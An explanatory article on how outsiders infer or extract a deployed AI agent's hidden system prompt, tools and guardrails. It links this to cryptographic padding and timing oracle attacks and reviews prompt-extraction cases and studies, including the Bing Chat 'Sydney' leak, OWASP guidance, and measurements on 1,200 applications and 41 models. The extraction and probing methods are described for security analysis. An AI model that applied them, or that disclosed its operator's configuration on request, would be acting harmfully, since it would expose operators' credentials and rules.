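# How deployed AI agents leak hidden configuration through their observable behavior

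## What a deployed agent keeps hidden and what an outsider can observe

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and can call software tools, so it can look up an order or pay a refund as well as write text. The company that deploys the agent, called the operator, often takes a model that someone else trained and configures it with written instructions, tool descriptions, filters and a program that connects them. Users normally see none of this configuration, but it affects what the agent writes, what it declines to do, which actions it takes and how long they take. An outsider who asks enough questions can use this behavior to infer part of what the operator meant to keep private.

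An outsider needs only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs and observe outputs without seeing the internals. Every customer has this access. The questions are how much an outsider can learn this way, how quickly, and whether the operator can do much about it.

### How an agent's input is put together

An imaginary online shop sells kettles and runs a customer-service agent. When a customer types one line about a leaking kettle, the model receives much more than that line. The shop's program starts the input with the system prompt, the operator's text that sets how the model should behave. It tells the model to be polite, discuss only orders and products, refund up to a certain sum without asking anyone, pass larger claims to staff, and never name the factory that makes the kettles. The program then adds the tool schemas, which describe each tool's name, purpose and parameters.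 This agent has three tools, for finding orders, paying refunds and handing a conversation to a person. Next, the program searches the shop's documents and adds the returns policy's passage on leaks, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The customer's line goes at the end. If the model responds with a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until there is a reply to show.

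All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes each new token from the whole sequence. Markers separate the operator's text from the customer's, and developers train models to give the operator's text more weight, but neither measure strictly enforces the separation. The public catalogue of software weaknesses known as CWE has an entry on this problem. According to the copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response center, CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a model often has no way to tell malicious instructions in its prompt from legitimate ones. A database can let a program use a record that the user isn't allowed to read, but a language model has no equivalent control. To follow the rule about refunds, it must have the rule in its input, and anything in its input can influence its output or even be copied there word for word.

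Eric (2026), in *Hidden Context Exposure*, a post on a Taiwanese developer site, tested whether the position of hidden text in the input affects whether it leaks. Eric wrote a fictitious policy containing three facts (a threshold, a routing code and the name of an archive queue) and placed it in turn in the system prompt, a block marked as developer instructions, a retrieved note and a tool description. The model was Gemma 4, whose weights are public. When the request was for an ordinary summary, none of 20 replies revealed the policy. When the request also asked for the policy, 19 of 20 replies got at least two of the three facts right, and the policy leaked from all four positions. Five runs for each combination, on one model, cannot show that one position is safer than another, and a model with more training in withholding its instructions might leak less.

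### The parts of hidden configuration

Hidden configuration is everything the operator sets but does not show. Some of it is in the model's input, such as the system prompt, the tool schemas and the internal policy text. The rest is outside that input. It can include a guardrail, which is a rule or classifier that blocks or changes inputs or outputs. The kettle shop's guardrail is a separate classifier that reads each draft reply and blocks any that contains another customer's address. The operator also chose a small, cheap model for simple questions and a larger one for complaints. A sub-agent, a second agent working for the first, checks customers' photographs of broken kettles for signs of fraud. The workflow runs this check after the order lookup and before any refund.

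If the main model has no text about the classifier or the sub-agent, it cannot repeat their settings however the outsider asks, though it may well confabulate (make up a plausible description). The customer can still observe their effects, since some replies never arrive and claims with a photograph take a few seconds longer.

### What an outsider can observe

The signals differ in who can see them and in how directly they depend on the hidden parts.

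| Signal | What the observer gets | What it may depend on at the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Wording, format and content of replies | System prompt, retrieved policy, choice of model |
| Refusals | Which requests fail, and in what words | Rules in the prompt, the address filter |
| Actions | Refunds paid, conversations handed to staff | Tools, refund limit, workflow |
| Token probabilities | Numbers for how likely the model found each token | Everything in the input, in finer detail than the text |
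| Visible reasoning | The model's working notes, in full or in summary | Rules and tools that bear on the request |
| Response time | Delay before the first word and between words | Model size, filters, sub-agents, reuse of stored computation |
| Encrypted traffic | Size and timing of data packets | Length of replies, number and order of steps |

Any customer can observe the agent's text, refusals and response times, as well as the actions that affect their own order. They can see token probabilities only if a programming interface returns them, and the agent's reasoning only if the operator leaves it visible. Someone on the network between the customer and the shop can observe the encrypted traffic of other people's conversations. Encryption hides the words but does not, by itself, hide how much data passes or when. Response time and packet size are side channels, which means they reveal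 information even though they are not part of the intended output.

### Oracles, sessions and bits

Suppose the kettle shop pays a claim immediately if it is within the refund limit and otherwise calls in a member of staff. The shop's response to each claim then shows whether the amount is within the limit, even though the shop has never published that limit. Cryptographers use the term "oracle" for a system whose observable reaction to a chosen input reveals information about a secret, whether or not the operator intended it to.

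Suppose the outsider knows that the limit is a multiple of $25, from $25 to $400, which leaves 16 possibilities. With a list of claims fixed in advance, the outsider would need 15 to be certain of finding the limit. Adaptive probing, which means choosing each query based on earlier replies, takes only four. A claim for $225 splits the 16 values into two groups of eight, the next claim splits the remaining group into two groups of four, and so on. Probing a real shop is harder because every claim needs an order behind it and leaves a record. If the agent behaves a little differently each time, the outsider also has to repeat claims to check the answers.

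A session is one conversation or connection, after which the system discards its temporary state. An outsider can generally open another session and ask again. The refund limit will be the same, so the outsider can combine evidence from several sessions. Combining evidence is less simple when the system draws a new value for each session.

The unit for this kind of accounting is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy measures an observer's uncertainty about a secret in bits. If the possible values of the secret have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

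H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and for N equally likely values this comes to log₂ N. The refund limit, with its 16 values, has an entropy of 4 bits, which is why four well-chosen questions settle it.

Now suppose that the shop has, unwisely, put a staff override code in the system prompt: six characters, each drawn at random from the 26 capital letters, 26 small letters and 10 digits. There are 62⁶ such codes, about 56.8 billion. One character has an entropy of log₂ 62, or 5.95 bits, and the whole code has six times that, about 35.7 bits. Leakage is the reduction in the observer's uncertainty, so an outsider who learns the first character has gained 5.95 bits and still faces some 916 million candidates. (The average reduction over all the replies an agent might give has its own name, mutual information.)

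An outsider could in principle identify the code with 36 yes-or-no questions, but only if each question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half. Guessing the complete code is also a yes-or-no question, but a "no" rules out only one of 56.8 billion candidates. How dangerous an oracle is therefore depends heavily on which questions it will answer, and also on how much information the secret holds. The instructions in a system prompt are ordinary prose, in which each character is fairly predictable from those before it, so they hold far fewer bits per character than a random code. An outsider who wants only the rules, not their exact wording, needs even fewer bits.

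### The Bing Chat instructions

The best-known early case of leakage was Bing Chat, a conversational version of Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft presented it in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), a Stanford student named Kevin Liu had its instructions the next day. Liu had no special access and typed requests for the text that came before the conversation. Getting an agent to state its hidden text is called prompt extraction. Liu did it by prompt injection, which means writing input that the model follows in place of the operator's instructions.

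The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) reproduced some of the rules. The chatbot was not to disclose its internal alias, Sydney, or write jokes or poems about influential politicians. If a user asked for the rules, it was to decline because they were "confidential and permanent".

The text's authenticity was less obvious at the time than it looks now. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the model might have hallucinated all of it, or that it might be out of date. Liu conceded that a date in the text was odd, but noted that the model recited similar text each time. That consistency is decent evidence that the text was real, though a model can also repeat a confabulation. Two years later, The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* treated the rule about the alias as a real instruction from Microsoft.

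### Whether a system prompt is a secret at all

Microsoft's rules included a statement that they were confidential, but the most widely used security guidance has since advised against relying on such confidentiality. That guidance comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of the ten worst risks in a given kind of software. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its 2025 list for applications built on language models, states that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. If a leaked prompt lets someone do damage, the underlying fault is that the developers stored a password in it or relied on the model for a check that ordinary code should perform. In one example, a bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its prompt. An attacker who reads the figure may try to bypass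 the limit, which is a serious danger if only the model enforces it.

In its 2025 entry, OWASP also warns that even if the exact wording never comes out, attackers "will almost certainly be able to determine many of the guardrails" by using the application and watching the results. The entry includes no measurements to support this.

The August 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026) renames the category "Hidden Context Exposure" and widens it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the project, lists system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information as possible hidden context. The advice is to assume that outsiders could discover all of it. According to Eric, the definition covers inference and reconstruction as well as direct extraction, so it includes piecing together the kettle shop's refund rule from its decisions.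 *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from the training company SecureFlag, describes an attacker who obtains only the tool schemas. Even without a leaked password, the attacker now has tool names and parameters to target.

After testing the experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents, OWASP ranked the risk eighth in the new edition, down from seventh, even though its definition is now wider. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, nevertheless describes the risk as having "risen in prominence", arguing that attackers increasingly map an agent's logic, tools and guardrails before they attack. Meiri was writing for Akamai, which sells a firewall meant to detect that kind of probing.

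When OWASP says that a system prompt is not a secret, it means that security must not depend on it. The operator may still lose money when the prompt's contents leak. Suppose the kettle shop follows OWASP's advice and moves the refund limit from the prompt into the refund tool's code. Nobody can now talk the agent into paying more than the limit. But customers can still infer the limit from which claims the shop pays at once, and a dishonest customer who learns it can keep every false claim just below it.

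0DIN's *Security boundary*, which sets out what a bug-bounty program for AI models will pay for, notes that some developers treat the system prompt as proprietary and that others want it undisclosed to keep a competitive advantage. 0DIN still rates prompt extraction as low in severity, but other graders are stricter. A July 2026 record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), describes a chat interface that sent administrators' system prompts to ordinary users' browsers. The flaw was scored 6.5 out of 10, with the loss of confidentiality marked as high. It was a conventional software flaw that exposed the prompts without anyone questioning the model, but the score reflects a judgment that the prompts were worth protecting.

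Some AI companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic began in August 2024 with the prompts for three of its Claude models (Willison, 2024). xAI followed in May 2025 with a public repository for the prompts of the Grok assistant and the Grok account on X, after an "unauthorized" change to the chatbot's prompt had led to a run of unprompted replies about "white genocide". That July, Willison quoted Igor Babuschkin of xAI as saying, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Babuschkin argued that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

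xAI and Anthropic have each published only some of their prompts. In the same July post, Willison pointed out that xAI's published history did not contain a line the company had blamed for antisemitic output from Grok. Later in 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several characters, including a "therapist" and a conspiracy theorist. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, though that description leaves out xAI's repository. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, as of late November 2026, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used in chats with web search turned on.

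## How padding and timing oracles recover a secret through repeated questions

Guessing all six characters of the kettle shop's override code at once takes up to 56.8 billion attempts. But if a program checks the code from left to right and reports the position of the first wrong character, an outsider can guess one character at a time. Each character takes 31.5 guesses on average, so the whole code takes about 190.

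Cryptographers have been finding servers that leak secrets through their responses since the 1990s. An error message or a slightly longer delay can reveal which part of a guess was right, even if the server never states it outright. Because these servers follow exact rules, cryptographers can calculate how many questions it takes to recover a secret.

### Block chaining and padding

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a block of fixed size, often 16 bytes. To encrypt a longer message, the sender cuts it into blocks. If the cipher handled each block separately, two identical blocks of text would produce two identical encrypted blocks, and an eavesdropper would notice. Cipher block chaining, or CBC, avoids this by mixing each block of text with the encrypted block before it. The mixing operation is XOR (written ⊕), which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.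 Applying the same XOR twice restores the original. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the blocks of text, y₁, y₂ and so on are the encrypted blocks, and E is encryption with the secret key, then

yᵢ = E(yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ)

The receiver reverses this. With D for decryption,

xᵢ = D(yᵢ) ⊕ yᵢ₋₁

Messages rarely fill their last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. In the usual scheme, a message one byte short gets a single byte with the value 1, a message three bytes short gets three bytes with the value 3, and so on. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that it ends in one of these patterns and removes the padding. If the ending matches none of them, the receiver treats the message as faulty, and its reaction often reveals the error to whoever sent it.

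### How a padding check reveals a byte

Serge Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) showed that this reaction is enough to decrypt a message without the key. An attacker who has captured an encrypted block y sends the server an invented block r followed by y. The server follows the rule above, computing D(y) ⊕ r, and checks the result for valid padding. The attacker can't see D(y), but can change any byte of the result by changing the corresponding byte of r.

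The attacker starts with the last byte of r and tries its 256 possible values. Almost all of them give a result with a meaningless ending, which the server rejects. One value gives a result that ends in 1, which is valid padding. Suppose the server accepts when the last byte of r is 74. The last byte of D(y) must then be 74 ⊕ 1, which is 75. To get the original text, the attacker XORs this with the last byte of the encrypted block that really came before y in the captured message. If that byte is 28, the result is 87, the code for the letter W. (Occasionally the server accepts because the result happens to end in 2, 2 or a longer pattern, and a few extra queries rule this out.)

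The attacker now knows the last byte of D(y) and can choose r so that the result ends in 2. The attacker then varies the second-to-last byte of r until the server accepts, which means the result ends in 2, 2. The attacker repeats this for each earlier byte, back to the start of the block.

Each byte takes about 128 attempts on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,048 (16 × 256 / 2). Vaudenay's example uses 8-byte blocks, which take about 1,024. Guessing a 16-byte block whole could take up to 256¹⁶ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For a block of b bytes with W possible values each, recovering it byte by byte takes about bW/2 attempts and guessing it whole takes up to Wᵇ, so doubling the block's length doubles the first number and squares the second.

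Each reaction reveals little information. If all 128 bits of the block are unknown, 2,048 queries yield an average of one-sixteenth of a bit each. Most queries only eliminate one of the 256 candidates for one byte. The attack is fast because the attacker can finish one byte before starting the next.

The attack works against any block cipher, however strong, because it doesn't require breaking the cipher. Vaudenay considered several repairs that leave the padding check exposed, such as encrypting everything twice in CBC mode, and found that similar attacks defeat them. Vaudenay recommended changing the order of operations so that the sender pads the message first and then adds an authentication code, a keyed checksum that reveals tampering. The receiver checks the code before the padding, so it rejects an invented message before the contents can affect anything.

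Protocols of the time differed in how much they exposed. WTLS, which protected connections from mobile phones, sent its padding warnings unencrypted and seldom closed the connection after one. Servers using IPsec, a protocol for private networks, silently discarded bad messages, though Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could detect the silence too. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, was harder to attack because a padding error ended the session. Vaudenay called a server that behaves this way a "bomb oracle". An attacker facing one has a 1 in 256 chance of recovering the last byte and a 1 in 65,536 chance of recovering the last two.

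### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA

Four years earlier, in 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher had published a padding attack on RSA, a different kind of encryption in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. García Escartín (2026) outlines how the attack works in *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge*. RSA treats the message as a very large number, M. Under a common padding standard, the bytes of M begin with 0 and 2, followed by random padding and then the content. A server that reveals whether a decrypted message starts correctly therefore reveals whether the decrypted number lies in a certain narrow range.

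RSA's arithmetic also lets the attacker turn an encryption of M into an encryption of M multiplied by any chosen number s, without decrypting anything. The product is reduced to its remainder after division by N, a large number in the public key. About one multiplier in 65,536 gives a result that starts correctly. Each success limits the possible values of M, and the attacker combines these limits until only one value remains.

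García Escartín's November 2026 paper describes a variant that needs far fewer queries if the attacker already knows the last three bytes of the message. Before each query, the attacker's computer tries about 65,000 multipliers on average to find one that gives a correct start if the next unknown bit is 0 and an incorrect start if it is 1. Each query then reveals one bit, the most a yes-or-no reaction can reveal. If the server checks the complete format and not just the first two bytes, some results fail for unrelated reasons, and the attacker needs roughly four to six queries per bit on average. An attacker who doesn't know the last three bytes first needs about 65,000 queries to get them.

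The number of queries an attacker needs depends on both the server and how well the attacker chooses them. Some older systems still use the standard that Bleichenbacher attacked, and García Escartín notes that exploitable oracles continue to turn up periodically despite automated searches for them.

### Secrets in the response time

A server that hides its error messages can still take longer to process some inputs than others. In 1996, Paul Kocher warned in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that attackers might find private keys by carefully measuring how long operations with those keys take. For instance, a simple program that raises a number to a secret power works through the exponent bit by bit. It squares once for every bit and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1, so the secret affects the running time.

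The early timing attacks were on smartcards and similar devices. *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) describes an attack on OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use for encryption. According to the paper, web servers were generally believed to be safe because they run so many other processes at the same time. The private key depended on two secret prime numbers, and an attacker who found one of them, q, could work out the key. OpenSSL's decryption time changed noticeably depending on whether the number it received was just below or just above q. An attacker could therefore search for q much as an outsider searches for the refund limit, by repeatedly testing which half of the remaining range contains it.

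The difference in time was only about 0.05% of the total, so each step took many measurements. Brumley and Boneh tested two candidate numbers for each bit of q, with 400 neighboring values for each candidate and seven timings of each value, or 5,600 queries per bit. They needed only the first 256 of the prime's 512 bits, since a known algorithm can find the rest. The attack took 1,433,600 queries and about two hours. It also worked across their campus network, with three routers and about half a mile between the attacking computer and the server.

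Brumley and Boneh also found that small changes to the software greatly affected the timing. With fewer than 359,000 queries, they recovered the key from a version of OpenSSL compiled without optimizations, and a minor patch to make decryption more efficient also altered the timing signal. An update could therefore create a leak in a program that showed none in testing. Brumley and Boneh preferred a defense called blinding, in which the server multiplies the input by a fresh random number before each decryption and removes the effect afterwards. The decryption time then depends on a number that the attacker did not choose and does not know. Blinding slows decryption by 2% to 10%.

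*Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (Crosby, Wallach and Riedi, 2009) measured how an attacker's distance from a server affects the timing differences they can detect. Client computers on the server's local network and across the Internet sent requests telling the server to wait between 100 nanoseconds and 8 milliseconds before replying, then recorded when each reply arrived. The experiment did not attack any secret. According to the preprint (Crosby, Riedi and Wallach, 2007), a simulated attacker with 1,000 measurements could reliably detect a difference of 200 nanoseconds on the local network. Over the Internet, the difference had to be 30 microseconds, 150 times as large.

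The obstacle was jitter, the random variation in how long data takes to cross a network. Crosby and colleagues reduced its effect by looking at the faster responses, though not the very fastest. This worked better than averaging many measurements, because some packets arrive very late and distort the average. Web server load added about 1 microsecond of jitter, compared with 20 from the Internet.

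### The price of noise

Suppose an outsider asks a yes-or-no question and the reaction is misleading with probability p, where p is less than one half. The outsider can ask repeatedly and go with the majority. If the errors are independent of one another, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the majority will be wrong with probability no greater than d after

n = ln(1/d) / (2(½ − p)²)

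repetitions. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.01, the top of the fraction is 4.61 and the bottom is 0.08, so 58 repetitions are enough.

The number of repetitions needed rises steeply as reactions get closer to coin flips. For the same 1% chance of error, an attacker needs 922 repetitions if reactions are misleading 45% of the time, and 23,026 if they are misleading 49% of the time. Greater certainty requires a much smaller increase. Reading a 16-byte block takes about 2,048 correct answers. To keep the chance of any mistake among them to about 1%, the attacker must reduce d to about 0.000005, but this only raises the number of repetitions per answer from 58 to 153. The whole block then takes about 313,000 queries, which is far more than 2,048 but still far fewer than 2¹²⁸.

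The formula gives a number of questions that is certain to be enough, but fewer are often enough. It also assumes that the outsider reduces each reaction to a yes or a no. A response time contains more information than that, because a time far from the usual range is stronger evidence than a borderline one.

### A password sent in many sessions

Vaudenay's attack did not work on TLS because an eavesdropper could not read the encrypted error messages, and because the first error ended the session, after which the two sides agreed on new keys. In *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003), Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues got around both obstacles and recovered a password for an email account.

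Canvel and colleagues used timing in place of the error message. The server checked the authentication code only if the padding was valid, so it took longer to respond to valid padding. They increased the difference by making their messages as long as the protocol allowed. On a local network, the server took an average of 21.57 milliseconds to respond to invalid padding and 23.63 milliseconds to respond to valid padding with a bad code. OpenSSL's developers had already responded to Vaudenay by making the two error messages identical, but the time difference remained, and the researchers found it even easier to see in the corrected version.

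Each failed attempt ended the session, but the attackers could continue in the next one because the email program, Outlook Express, kept logging in despite the errors. By default it logged in every five minutes, once for each mail folder, so an account with five folders sent the same password, in the same position, 60 times an hour. Each session used new keys, which made the encrypted password look different. The attackers could still ask the same question about the password itself, such as whether a block of it ended in a certain letter, by adapting the question to the encrypted blocks they captured in the current session.

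The individual timings were noisy. Canvel and colleagues approximated them by two bell curves about 2 milliseconds apart, each with a standard deviation of 1.86 milliseconds. With a cutoff halfway between the averages, a single measurement would be wrong about 29% of the time. The majority-vote formula gives 58 repetitions for an error rate of 30%, but they needed far fewer because they weighed each measurement by how strongly it favored one explanation and stopped once the evidence was strong enough. This made the attack four to five times as efficient as taking a fixed number of measurements for every guess.

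The attack needs even fewer sessions when it uses knowledge about likely passwords. For a block of eight completely random bytes, the calculated number of sessions for a 50% chance of success was 4,239. If the password came from a list of 712,786 eight-letter words and the attacker tried the likeliest letters first, 166 sessions would be enough, and 380 would give a 99% chance. If Outlook checked for mail every minute, 166 sessions would take about half an hour.

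The conditions favored the attackers, who were close to the server and could control its settings. They had to configure it to accept only block ciphers, because Outlook would otherwise have chosen a cipher that needs no padding. The position of the password in the message also sometimes kept them from recovering its last few characters. Even so, the experiment showed that using new keys in every session does not protect a secret that stays the same.

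### Lucky Thirteen

Later versions of the TLS standard told servers to send the same error message for both kinds of failure and to check the authentication code even when the padding was invalid. With invalid padding, a server can't determine where the message ends or how much text to check, so the standard advised assuming that there was no padding. This left a small timing difference, which the standard described as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

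*Lucky Thirteen* (AlFardan and Paterson, 2013) showed that the time TLS takes to check a message can reveal whether its padding is valid. The authentication code processes text in chunks of 64 bytes, and a message just over a certain length requires an extra round of computation, which took less than a microsecond. Because TLS adds 13 bytes of its own to the calculation, AlFardan and Paterson could construct messages that fell just under the limit if they ended in at least two bytes of valid padding, and just over it otherwise.

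This oracle was much weaker than Vaudenay's. The attacker had to get two bytes right at once to see any difference, which meant up to 65,536 attempts instead of 256. With 128 timings for each attempt, that came to about 8.4 million sessions for one block, and the attacker had to be on the same local network as the server. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that these sessions would take 64 hours on their equipment. After the first two bytes, each of the others took at most 256 attempts. They did not run the full attack on TLS, but they did recover a single byte whose neighbor they already knew, with complete success at 65,536 sessions and 93% success at half that number. DTLS, a related protocol for uses such as voice calls, was far more exposed because an error does not end the session, so an attacker could make every attempt in a single session.

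A simpler experiment in the same paper shows the effect of noise. AlFardan and Paterson tried to tell from the server's response time which of two known messages it had received. They were right 75.6% of the time with one timing, 91.4% with eight, 98.3% with 32, and every time with 128. They decided by whether the median timing was above a threshold, which is in effect a majority vote. For the single-timing error rate of 24.4%, the formula gives 36 repetitions for 99% reliability, and their results passed 99% between 32 and 64.

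AlFardan and Paterson explain on their web page about the attack that adding a random delay to every response doesn't stop it, because the attacker can average out the delays with more samples. They helped OpenSSL and other developers prepare patches that removed the timing difference. For the long term, they recommended replacing CBC with newer methods that combine encryption and authentication. They did not consider the attack a significant danger to ordinary users at the time, because it required a determined attacker close to the server and a large number of sessions.

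Paterson and others had already proved that this part of TLS was secure, provided that a server never revealed why decryption had failed. The proof was correct, but real servers did not meet that condition. Whether a server meets it also depends on what the attacker can observe. In *STACCO*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2017) reported that almost all widely used TLS software had by then hidden its oracles from attackers on the network. They ran the software inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that is supposed to keep a program's data secret even from the computer's own operating system. A malicious operating system could not read the data, but it could observe which parts of the program ran, and this made all five libraries they examined vulnerable again. Reading one encrypted block took 25,717 queries with one library and 48,388 with another, and they estimated that such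 attacks would take no more than one or two hours.

### What an oracle attack needs

These attacks work only if the secret stays the same while the attacker collects evidence. The server's private key stayed the same through 1.4 million queries, and the email password stayed the same while every encryption key protecting it changed. Canvel and colleagues noted that the online banks they knew of avoided the problem by having customers respond to a new challenge at each login instead of sending a password, which leaves an attacker no repeated text to work on.

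The system's reaction must also depend on only part of the secret. A login page that accepts or rejects a whole password is an oracle, but an attacker can use it only to test guesses at the whole password. The padding check was dangerous because an attacker could hold the rest of the pattern fixed and make the result depend on a single byte. Lucky Thirteen depended on two bytes at once, and this alone meant the first step took 256 times as many guesses.

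Finally, the attacker needs enough queries, and noise increases the number needed. Ending the session at the first error was a good defense for TLS until the attackers found a program that logged in again automatically. The banks also blocked accounts after several failures, which limited the total number of queries across sessions.

### Where the comparison with language models is weak

These attacks suit the kettle shop's refund check if ordinary code performs it, because the code always treats the same claim the same way. When a server accepts the padding, the attacker can solve an equation for the hidden byte, but a language model's reactions follow no exact rule that an outsider could write down. If an agent declines to discuss a kettle factory, the reason could be a line in the system prompt, the model's training, a separate filter or the way the customer phrased the question.

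Repeating the question removes random variation but may not show whether the model declined because of its prompt or its training. If the cause is training, the model may well decline all 58 times, and the majority vote will make the outsider more confident in a wrong conclusion about the prompt. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that each reaction is right more often than not. AlFardan and Paterson could check these assumptions on their own server, where they knew the right answers, but someone probing a company's agent usually can't. Query counts such as 2,048 and proven limits on total leakage therefore don't carry over to an agent unless its reactions can be described just as precisely.

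In other respects an agent is an easier target than a TLS server. The servers in these attacks never sent out their private keys, so the attackers had to assemble the secrets from reactions that each revealed at most one bit. A language model may copy out its system prompt, as Bing Chat did for Kevin Liu. The outsider may not need an exact copy either. A private key with one wrong digit is useless, but a dishonest customer could learn nearly everything worth knowing from a rough paraphrase of the shop's refund rules.

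## Agents that state their own instructions, and how the result is checked

An agent that complies when someone asks for its instructions can reveal thousands of bits in a single reply, while a padding check reveals at most one bit per query. Ordinary English carries very roughly one bit per character, so a system prompt of 500 words, or about 3,000 characters, holds about 3,000 bits. An outsider with a perfect yes-or-no oracle would need about 3,000 questions to recover that much. If the kettle shop's agent copies out its prompt, it reveals the refund limit, the factory's name and the override code in one reply.

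However, the reply comes with no proof that it is accurate. The model may have copied its instructions, paraphrased them, mixed them with things it learned in training, or made them up entirely. Since outsiders rarely have the true prompt to compare with the reply, they mostly ask several times and check whether the answers agree. The main difficulty in judging these results is deciding how much that agreement proves.

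### Checking extractions against each other

The method goes back to *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023), which tested it on prompts the researchers had set themselves. They gave 11 language models prompts from three collections and sent each one up to 105 requests per prompt. They counted an extraction as approximately correct if it contained at least 90% of the true prompt's tokens in the right order. By this measure, they recovered between 68% and 95% of prompts, depending on the model. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now long out of date.

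Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if different requests produce the same text, the model is less likely to be making it up. They trained a classifier on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, using the other extractions of the same prompt as evidence. When the classifier was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for most of the models. But every model in the test had a real prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier can recognize a model that has none.

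Zhang and colleagues also tried to extract system prompts from several commercial chatbots, including Claude 3, for which one version of the prompt was public. Their Claude 3 extractions in several languages matched each other, but they lacked three sentences from the public version and contained one extra. Zhang and colleagues thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt since that version became public.

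A recovered prompt can also help reveal which model the operator chose. Zhang and colleagues gave their extracted prompts to six candidate models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 test services.

### A measurement of 1,200 applications

In the largest study of deployed applications, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in category, function and popularity. Applications on the GPT Store and Poe rely mainly on a system prompt, while the other four platforms also let developers add tools and workflows.

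Yang and colleagues took their requests from public collections and sent each one ten times, because a model's replies vary. When they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output was the system prompt. Otherwise, they counted the output as a leak only if text with the same meaning appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers who reviewed the logs separately agreed that it was one.

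The researchers found leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81% on the most resistant platform to 93.5% on the least resistant. The paper does not identify which platform had which rate. The total combines leaks that developers confirmed with leaks that the researchers judged by agreement.

The seven-of-ten rule could undercount leaking applications, because one that discloses its prompt half the time has only a 17% chance of doing so in seven or more of ten tries. The rule could also count a stable confabulation as a leak, but this is less of a worry here than in some other studies. The applications on these platforms have system prompts to disclose, and a model is unlikely to keep inventing the same detailed instructions for one particular travel planner.

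About 52% of the leaking applications, or about 550, had prompts that included an instruction not to disclose the prompt. This percentage doesn't measure how well such instructions work, because nobody could read the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak. But even if all 136 had such an instruction, about 80% of the applications with one would have leaked, so that is the minimum rate.

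Every leaked prompt contained the application's main tasks and rules, which Yang and colleagues consider enough to clone it. More sensitive content was much rarer. Workflow details, such as workflow names and parameters, appeared in 5.1% of leaking applications, private documents in 4.7%, and developers' personal details, including some home addresses, in 2.9%. A few leaks, mostly on one platform, contained the platform's own rules for resisting attacks on the model.

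Only about 17 of the leaking applications (1.6%) exposed credentials or similar access details, but those leaks could do the most direct damage. A popular travel planner had its key for Amap, a Chinese map service, in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense. The developer canceled the key after hearing from the researchers.

Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers. Many who replied were surprised because they had assumed that users could not see system prompts, and some removed personal information or revoked credentials. All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability, while the other four gave it no formal rating. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's public policy that model safety issues fit poorly into a bug-bounty program because they are not separate bugs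 that a developer can fix directly. When Yang and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still waiting to hear what the platforms would change.

### JustAsk and its 41 models

Yang and colleagues used a fixed set of requests, whereas *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) used an AI agent that adapts to each target. The researchers gave this agent, JustAsk, 28 predesigned conversational strategies, half for single messages and half for longer exchanges. It records what has worked on the current target and favors strategies that have either worked well or been tried little. JustAsk had up to 20 attempts at each of 41 models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as they stood in January 2026.

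For most of these models, Zheng and colleagues had no true prompt to check against, so they defined success as agreement between extractions. They converted each extracted text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. For two texts A and B with embeddings a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(A, B) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Zheng and colleagues measured the similarity between repeated extractions with the same strategy and between extractions with different strategies. They averaged the two figures and counted an average of at least 0.7 as success.

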